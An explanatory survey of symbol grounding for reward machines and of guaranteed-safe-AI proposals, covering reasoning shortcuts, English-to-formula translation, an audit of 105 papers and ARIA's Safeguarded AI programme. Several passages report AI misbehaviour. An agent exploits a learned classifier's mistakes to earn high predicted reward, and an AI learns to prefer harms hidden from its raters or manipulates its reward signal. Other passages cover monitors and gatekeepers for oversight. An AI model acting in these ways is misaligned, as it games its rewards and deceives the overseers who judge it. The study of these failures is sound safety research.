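A network called the *grounder* gives each observation a probability for every symbol. The automaton, written as tables of numbers, turns these into probabilities for its own states and then for each possible reward. Every step is multiplication and addition, so the error in the predicted reward can be traced back to the grounder. Suppose the grounder gives a picture of a puddle a 0.6 probability of being *wet*, so that the cup automaton moves to *failed* with the same probability. If the environment then signals failure, the loss is $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$.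 With a probability of 0.9, the loss would be 0.11, so training raises the probability of *wet* for that picture, although nobody has labelled it.

Umili and colleagues tested this in a small grid with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a lava cell. The agent observed either its coordinates or a 64-by-64-pixel colour image. One task was to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order. An agent rewarded only at the end could learn only that the last image showed one of those three things, so they used rewards that rise as the automaton gets closer to its goal. Over five training runs per task, their agents performed nearly as well as agents given the true labels, especially when they observed coordinates, and mostly did much better than recurrent networks.

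The agents learn without a labelling function of their own, but the simulator needs one to calculate the rewards. With rewards for partial progress, it needs the right label at every step. In a real flat, a person would have to notice and report each splash, which is less work than labelling every image but requires the same kind of knowledge. The method also uses the simple belief update, so it counts repeated looks at the same floor as new evidence.

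### Wrong meanings that fit every run

A grounder can predict every reward correctly while mapping observations to the wrong symbols. Umili and colleagues describe such a *reasoning shortcut* as a renaming of the symbols that leaves the formula's value unchanged on all the training data.

In a small example, every patch of floor is *wet*, *rug* or *bare*, and a robot trains on the task "keep off wet floors and rugs", or $\Box\,\neg\mathit{wet} \wedge \Box\,\neg\mathit{rug}$. Its grounder wrongly labels puddles *rug* and rugs *wet*. The user later gives the robot the task $\Box\,\neg\mathit{wet}$.

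| Floors crossed | Training task, true symbols | Training task, swapped | New task, true symbols | New task, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare only | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Bare and a puddle | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Bare and a rug | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| All three | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The swap changes nothing on the training task, and more runs wouldn't expose it, because the formula treats the two symbols alike. But on the new task, the robot drives around the rugs and through the puddles.

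There are $3^3 = 27$ ways to give each kind of floor one of the three symbols. Four produce the right verdict on every run of the training task, since it doesn't matter which of the two forbidden names a puddle or a rug gets. Four assignments work for the task "never enter a wet area", which doesn't distinguish rugs from bare floor. Only the correct assignment works for both tasks. A second task can remove shortcuts that no amount of data from the first would remove, if it treats the symbols differently.

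Umili and colleagues wrote an algorithm that counts the assignments a task can't rule out even with every possible run as data. Their tasks with five symbols have $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible assignments. On average, 27.3 remained for tasks that only required visits, and 6 for tasks that also had something to avoid. By their formula, both figures include the correct assignment. They consider these numbers low, which is fair as a proportion of the total. But one remaining assignment that swaps two symbols is enough to send a robot into a puddle, and the count doesn't measure how often training ends up with that assignment.

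The count also covers only the renaming of whole symbols. It leaves out errors like that of a robot that mistakes polished tiles for water and so applies *wet* to some dry surfaces. The robot's rewards can correct this error only if some of its training runs cross polished tiles.

### Symbols without names

Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, also drop the formula. Their agent learns the grounder and the automaton together, from observations and rewards alone. In the same grid environments, with automata of 5 or 30 states, it generally earned more reward than recurrent networks, most clearly on tasks with something to avoid. Dewidar and Umili attribute this to the immediate penalties for violations. They gave the agent the true number of symbols, five, which they say would be unknown in many real settings.

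They present the learned automaton as more explainable than a recurrent network because it is small and finite, which is true of its structure but not of its symbols. The symbols are labelled only "symbol 1" to "symbol 5", and renumbering them the same way in both the grounder and the automaton changes no prediction, so there are $5! = 120$ equally good versions. An engineer who wants to forbid wet floors must first find out which symbol stands for them. There may be none, because the agent may have solved its task without separating wet floors from rugs.

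### One grounder for ten thousand formulas

In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) keep formulas as task specifications and train an agent on 10,000 of them. They combine neural reward machines with LTL2Action, an earlier system that rewrites a formula as the agent completes parts of it. All tasks share one grounder, and the system rewrites the formula according to the grounder's top prediction at each step. As in LTL2Action, the agent receives a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure.

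These rewards are as sparse as the ones that single-task agents had struggled with. Pannacci and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety of tasks, and the 27 assignments above suggest why. An episode without any reward normally provides little training signal, so they discard it unless the rewritten formula had reached "true" or "false". In that case the grounder must have made a mistake, which makes the episode useful for training.

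They compared their agent with one that had the true labels and with a 2020 method that builds a separate network from modules for each formula. The table gives average returns over five training runs, with 1,000 test episodes each.

| Environment and tasks | Learned symbols | Modular method of 2020 | True symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of items, sequences | 1.000 | 0.951 | 1.000 |
| The same, longer than in training | 0.999 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
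| Grid of items, with one item to avoid | 0.990 | 0.031 | 0.992 |
| The same, longer than in training | 0.767 | −0.016 | 0.745 |
| Coloured zones on a plane, sequences | 0.999 | 0.903 | 0.999 |
| The same, with more sequences at once | 0.930 | 0.138 | 0.983 |
| Coloured zones, with one zone to avoid | −0.008 | −0.012 | 0.002 |

In the grid, having to learn the symbols hardly hindered the agent, and the grounder converged after about 5 per cent of the training. It converged faster on tasks that included something to avoid, as one would expect if such tasks allow fewer shortcuts.

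The last row shows that an accurate grounder doesn't guarantee a successful agent. The grounder identified more than 95 per cent of the zones correctly, yet the agent failed. The agent with the true symbols also failed, so the difficulty lay in learning to act. The row therefore can't show how much the grounder's remaining errors would harm an agent that could act. For sequences, such errors did little harm, perhaps because an agent that misjudges the edge of a zone can drive further in. Under an "always avoid" condition, an agent that enters a forbidden zone can't undo the violation.

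Each of these symbols means that the agent is at a certain item or in a certain zone, and exactly one is true at each step. "The cup is on the user's desk" differs because it concerns two objects and can be true while the robot is somewhere else. Pannacci and colleagues leave symbols that go beyond the agent's location to future work.

### Labels for the symbols, none for the task

Li and colleagues take the opposite approach in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, labelling the symbols and leaving out the rewards. Their agent trains a classifier on a fixed set of recorded runs in which every step is labelled with the propositions true at that step. Someone can then give the agent any reward machine over those propositions, and it practises in the environment while calculating its own rewards from the classifier's output. Because the symbols are labelled, there is no danger of swapping them unless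 the labels are wrong.

In the experiments, a handwritten labelling function supplied the labels, though Li and colleagues point out that people could do this instead. A program that moved at random produced the recordings for a grid of coloured shapes. For a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes, a person steered the arm and touched at most one box in each recording.

Random practice with the arm would almost never lift a box, so the agent needs some signal of progress. From the recordings, it learns to estimate how close it is to making each proposition true and how close it is to making it false. It combines these estimates by taking the larger for "or" and the smaller for "and". This is crude, because an agent halfway between a red circle and a blue triangle is close to something red and close to a triangle, so it seems close to a red triangle even if there isn't one. Harnad's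 zebra had the same weakness, since a horse behind a striped fence could pass for one. But the estimates serve only as hints during learning, and they are added in a form that doesn't change which behaviour is best.

In the grid, the agent's average return was 1.00, the maximum, on a task to visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order while avoiding triangles. A network trained to imitate the recordings, given the task as a formula, scored −0.84, the same as the recordings' average. With the arm, the agent's average return for holding up the red box was 1,538, compared with 736 in the best recording. It also learned to pick up all three boxes in order, which no recording showed. Finding and lifting the green box was harder, with an average of 0.61 out of 1. Without the progress estimates, every score with the arm was zero.

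Li and colleagues also trained another network to predict the rewards of whole tasks directly from the recordings. With the arm, an agent trained on these predictions earned high predicted rewards but almost no reward under the true labels. Any agent whose rewards depend on a learned classifier has an incentive to find the classifier's mistakes. Li and colleagues' main agent avoided this problem in their tests, but they acknowledge that ambiguous propositions could still lead to harmful behaviour.

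### From English to a formula

Most users will give instructions in English. Language models can translate these into formal languages, as the system Lang2LTL did for navigation commands in 2023. Li and colleagues also show that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, can turn English descriptions of rewards into reward machines without examples or prior exposure to the environment.

A program can immediately check whether such a translation is well formed, but a well-formed translation may not match what the user meant. For example, "feed the cat whenever its bowl is empty" can be translated using *empty* for the state of the bowl, *feed* for the act of filling it, and an arrow for "if … then". All three of these formulas are well formed, and a planner could satisfy any of them.

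| Formula | What is enough to satisfy it |
|---|---|
| $\Box(\mathit{empty} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\mathit{feed})$ | Filling the bowl at some time after it becomes empty |
| $\Diamond(\mathit{empty} \wedge \mathit{feed})$ | Filling an empty bowl once, and never again |
| $\Diamond(\mathit{empty} \rightarrow \mathit{feed})$ | Doing nothing, if there is food in the bowl at any step |

The third formula resembles the first, but "if the bowl is empty, feed" is true at any step when the bowl isn't empty, so a robot that starts with a full bowl has finished the task before it moves. Even under the first formula, the cat could wait a year to be fed, since "eventually" has no deadline.

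This also affects how to interpret a translator's accuracy. Researchers who compare its output with human-written formulas have to test for logical equivalence, because $\Box\,\neg\mathit{wet}$ and $\neg\Diamond\,\mathit{wet}$ are different strings with the same meaning. The resulting accuracy measures agreement with the people who wrote the formulas, so a translator that misreads an instruction in the same way they did is marked correct.

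The translation can also misdescribe the scene. The 2024 system ViLaIn turns an instruction and an observed scene into a planning problem, which lists the objects, their initial state and the goal. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, note that such a problem can be grammatical and solvable without matching the scene. If it places the cup on the table when the cup is in the dishwasher, a planner will still find a valid plan for picking the cup up from the table.

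### An audit of 105 papers

Guo and colleagues make this point in an audit of 105 papers on agents that use language to perceive and act. For each paper, they identified what language was supposed to contribute, such as defining the task or choosing among skills, and recorded what kinds of evidence the paper reported for it.

| Evidence reported | Papers |
|---|---|
| A traceable route from the language to the agent's behaviour | 105 (100%) |
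| A test in which altering the language-based part affects behaviour | 97 (92.4%) |
| A comparison that rules out the main alternative explanation | 85 (81.0%) |
| A check of the content against the actual scene or its constraints | 76 (72.4%) |
| An observed outcome that changes what the agent does next | 30 (28.6%) |

The first row is 100 per cent because Guo and colleagues included only papers with such a route. Most papers show that language makes a difference to behaviour, but fewer than a third, in the bottom row, show an agent noticing a result and acting differently because of it. Even those papers don't necessarily show that the second attempt went better. Some systems never check results. Statler, which keeps a written record of the state of the world, may update it after the robot tries to do something, without any observation that it succeeded. For the cup robot, this would mean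 recording *cup* as true when its gripper opens, wherever the cup lands.

A high success rate can't show that a system has learned what its symbols refer to. In one system, CogACT, changing the part that generates movements substantially changed the success rate, even though the part that handles vision and language stayed the same. Someone who saw only the scores might have credited the improvement to better grounding.

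The 72.4 per cent figure also needs some care because it includes checks against a simulator's internal state. Guo and colleagues stress that such a check can show agreement with the simulator's model but not robustness in a real room. The same limit applies to neural reward machines, their successors and *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, all of which were tested in simulation.

The percentages are rough. The 105 papers aren't a complete or representative sample, one author led the coding, and Guo and colleagues don't claim any measure of agreement between coders. They also judged only what the papers reported, so a check missing from a paper doesn't prove that the system would have failed it.

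For language that defines a task, one recommended test is to change the instruction while keeping the scene and the robot's abilities fixed. This takes little effort and would have caught the swapped symbols. In a flat with one puddle and one rug, a tester could first say "never enter a wet area" and then "never drive on a rug". A robot with the two symbols swapped would go round the rug under the first instruction.

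## Formal specifications as safety guarantees, 2011 to 2026

A tester can catch a robot that has swapped two symbols by varying the instruction, but only in the situations she tries. If the instruction is "do not injure anyone", a failure her tests miss could put somebody in hospital. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in safety-critical AI, and that developers should provide quantitative guarantees, ideally proofs. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but once engineers had better theory, fewer than 0.4 per cent failed per decade.

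### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues' *guaranteed safe AI* adds three parts to an AI system. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* assesses how well the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

The world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. It returns a set because the designer may not know all the probabilities. She may have measured how often the robot's wheels slip but not know how likely the user is to step backwards. The specification $\psi$ gives each pair of a policy $\pi$ and a world model $m$ a score $\psi(\pi, m)$ between 0 and 1. The score could be the lowest probability, over everything the model allows, that nobody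 gets injured during a day's work. The verifier calculates or estimates the score, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range, such as above 0.9999. Dalrymple and colleagues think that society should ideally choose the acceptable risk by collective deliberation.

The model separates states from observations, so the specification can refer to people instead of camera images. Under such a specification, a robot can't improve its score by taping over its camera.

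Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety each version would provide. The table applies their scales to "do not injure anyone".

| Part | What it must supply | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | What could happen to people after each action | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved to be a sound simplification of physics |
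| Specification | Which outcomes count as injuries | An English sentence that a black-box AI interprets | A handwritten formal definition covering all the relevant kinds of harm |
| Verifier | A limit on the probability of injury | Improvised tests | A proved upper bound |

People can rely on a proof checker, which may need only a few hundred lines of code, instead of understanding the whole proof. But they still have to understand the specification and the model, because the checker cannot verify that either is right.

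### Where "injure" gets its content

Household robots are among the applications that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, but they state the requirement that no harm comes to people only in English. An appendix to their paper offers a formal definition of harm. It uses causal models, like the definition of intention by Halpern, who is one of the co-authors. Each outcome $o$ has a utility $u(o)$ between 0 and 1, and each situation has a *default utility* $d$, which represents what is normal or expected. An event that causes outcome $o$ is harmful if

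$$u(o) < d \quad\text{and}\quad u(o) < u(o'),$$

where $o'$ is the outcome that some alternative event would have caused instead.

Suppose the user trips in the hall, and the robot could catch her but stands still. She breaks her wrist, which has utility 0.3; being caught would have had utility 1. If the default utility is 0.9, because people in the flat are usually unhurt, the robot has harmed her. But if the default is what would have happened without a robot, it is 0.3, and the robot has done no harm. Whoever writes the model must choose the default. Dalrymple and colleagues call this definition of harm a starting point and acknowledge that using it in a complex world model would be a challenge.

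The designer also has to specify which physical states count as a broken wrist. One option on their scale is a logical formula whose predicates are neural networks trained to connect human concepts to physical states. "Injured" then means whatever the network classifies as injured, so the proof inherits the network's errors and learned shortcuts.

Alternatively, she can replace the word with a condition that is easier to define and verify, such as "the robot never moves while touching a person". But this condition allows the robot to park at the top of a dark staircase, where someone could trip over it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such proxies can match people's judgements in normal situations and still fail when a system optimises for them. In either case, people supply the meaning of "injure" through labels, utilities or rules, and the verifier does not check that meaning.

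### When the agent replaces its model

A specification written in terms of an agent's world model may become undefined when the agent adopts a new model. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He imagines an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't treat atoms as basic objects, its old goal no longer determines which states it should prefer.

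His solution is to translate each new state into old ones. Let $U_0$ be the utility function on the old model, and let $\phi(s' \mid s)$ be the probability with which the new state $s$ corresponds to the old state $s'$. The utility of $s$ is then

$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_0(s').$$

De Blanc looks for $\phi$ together with a map in the opposite direction, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse. The maps should let each model predict the other as closely as possible. For example, if the agent translates a new state into the old model, takes an action there and translates back, the result should be nearly the same as if it had taken the action in the new model. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc measures the mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from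 another, and searches for the maps that minimise the total.

In De Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. His program ran ten searches from random starting points. The best map it found matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and splits the new corridor's middle cell almost equally between the two old middle cells.

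The table shows the utilities this map gives to the new cells. The second goal is not in de Blanc's paper, but his map determines the result.

| Original goal | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand in the second cell from the left | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |

The first goal keeps its meaning because the agent can see the right end. The second becomes partly ambiguous because the new middle cell is two steps from both ends, while each old middle cell was one step from one end and two from the other. Standing in the middle now earns half the reward, whether or not the designer would have wanted that.

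A similar problem could arise with injuries. Suppose the robot's first model of a person contains only "unhurt", "bruised" and "bleeding", and a better model adds "concussed". Someone with a concussion may at first look and act much like someone who is unhurt, so a map based on appearance and behaviour could give concussion a high utility, even though the user would call it an injury.

De Blanc considers his method ad hoc and too slow for large models. The method also requires the agent to keep the same sensors and motors. He notes that a goal defined entirely over sensor inputs avoids the crisis, because the set of possible inputs stays the same. But he rejects such goals, because designers care about the environment and an agent may manipulate the signal that represents it. Bennett and Maruyama's definition of a task also avoids the crisis, as long as the hardware doesn't change.

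### Things that exist in a person's model

De Blanc's method needs both models written out as matrices. The user's idea of an injury comes from her own model of the world, which isn't available in that form. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that people mostly value *latent variables*, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer instead of observing directly. People also care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates. A daughter wants her father not to be injured, even if she will never find out whether he was.

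The *pointers problem* is to determine which variables in the world, or in an AI's model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Some of the person's latent variables have no counterpart. For example, if she values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, an AI can't make them happy. An AI that adopts her model will repeat her mistakes, but her values may be undefined in a better model.

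Asking people to judge results doesn't solve the problem. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and learns from her rankings. She ranks a world low if she notices mass graves in its news pictures, so the AI may learn to prefer massacres that don't reach the news. Similarly, if the daughter rates videos of her father's day with the robot, the robot may learn to avoid only visible bruises.

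Wentworth thinks at least some concepts correspond to something in the world. Trees form a pattern that recurs in many places, and studying one tree helps to predict others, so even an alien with a different model could recognise the pattern. Broken bones probably form such a pattern too. It is less clear which variables in a robot's model would match "humiliated" or "frightened", if the user also counts those as injuries.

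### A proof about the model

Even if people agree on what counts as an injury, the proof covers only what happens in the world model. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the three-part scheme just moves the problem, because developers must now show that their model matches the world closely enough.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) illustrates this with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs would not make its onboard software fail. The guarantee didn't cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only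 from about 50 to 40 per cent.

He thinks models of people are much further from what such proofs need. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a cell chosen for its simplicity, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A model of a particular body also needs measurements of that body. For example, whether a push from the household robot breaks someone's hip depends partly on the strength of her bones, which the robot's camera can't measure. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect physics can't show whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

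Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a machine is the one described in the proof, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. Cryptography can tie a certificate to a particular system, but someone still has to make sure that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

### Conservative models and narrow domains

Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 proposal, answers these criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model can support a guarantee without being exact, as long as it is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows everything the real system could do and perhaps some things it couldn't.

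For example, a model could allow the user to walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. Suppose the robot drives at 0.5 metres per second and brakes steadily to a stop in 0.4 seconds. It covers 0.1 metres in that time, and she covers at most 0.8. If the robot starts braking as soon as she is within 0.9 metres, a verifier can prove that it will have stopped before they touch. The proof doesn't require predicting where she will go or modelling her bones.

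The guarantee requires correct distance readings and assumes that people move no faster than 2 metres per second. A person who trips can fall faster than that, so the model would be unsound in a situation where injuries are especially likely. Raising the assumed limit makes the guarantee safer but the robot less useful. Even with the limit at 2 metres per second, the robot can't drive past someone in a corridor a metre wide.

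Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. She suggests that one could show a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair would let the virus in. This is far easier than Dickson's simulation of a whole body, though it would also reject some useful gene therapies. But the method for predicting these interactions must never miss a dangerous pair, and the check covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, inserting a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

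Ammann also rejects the choice between certainty and a mere estimate, since a verifier can prove an upper limit on a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to include doubts about the model. If the system provably meets its specification in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the system meets it in reality over $n$ steps with probability at least

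$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

Suppose the robot works eight hours a day, each step lasts a second, and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. The guarantee is about 0.97 for one day but only 0.00003 for a year. A guarantee that low is no longer useful, although an injury may still be unlikely. To guarantee 99 per cent for a year, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about one in a billion. A billion steps would take almost 32 years, so observation alone is unlikely to establish such a small error rate before the robot goes on sale.

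Ammann suggests guaranteeing safety over short periods, with a simpler backup controller. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next couple of steps. A monitor compares sensor readings with the model's predictions and switches to the backup if they disagree. This suits a robot that can safely stop, but a robot helping someone down the stairs may not be able to let go safely. The approach also depends on the monitor detecting the error in time.

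Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general reply to doubts about world models, arguing that sufficiently accurate models must be possible because an AI that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would itself need accurate predictions. But a dangerous AI needs to predict only the results of one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every action a system might take. The people who must check an AI's internal model may also be unable to read it.

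Their stronger argument is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that theirs states them where others can inspect them. For example, an engineer can object to the assumption that people move no faster than 2 metres per second, because a falling person can exceed that speed.

Ammann limits the proposal to areas that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. She considers it unsuitable for chatbots and less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people do. A home robot has that problem unless its model allows for every movement a person could make.

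### Proofs in use and the Safeguarded AI programme

The verified systems with the clearest evidence are programs and computer components. In the American HACMS programme, formally verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained hacking attempts on real systems, one of which was a manned helicopter. This was a real success, but a helicopter whose software withstands attacks can still crash. Ammann says that useful applications of guaranteed safe AI already exist or are close in passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles, but doesn't say what anyone has proved about them.

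Software is easier partly because its specification can use symbols that the hardware defines. "This program cannot write to that block of memory" refers to bits and addresses, so nobody has to build detectors for them. The model can still leave out physical properties of the hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have exploited such properties to break into some formally verified systems.

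Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme initially led by Dalrymple, to build tools for this kind of guarantee. The original plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical fields. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

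In late 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop the machine-learning part of the plan. ARIA (2025) explained that it now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway, because general-purpose AI was improving quickly. It moved £18m to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out its new aims in the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is also putting £22m into eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware.

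Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore also funds work to help people write and audit these, and to decide whose view of acceptable risk they should reflect. One type of specification in the thesis limits the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. The robot that lets its user fall may meet a specification of this type.

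The programme runs until the end of 2027 and plans to move on to systems that combine software with physical processes as its tools mature. One planned demonstration is balancing an energy grid. The thesis also lists robots in human environments as a possible application, without giving a date.
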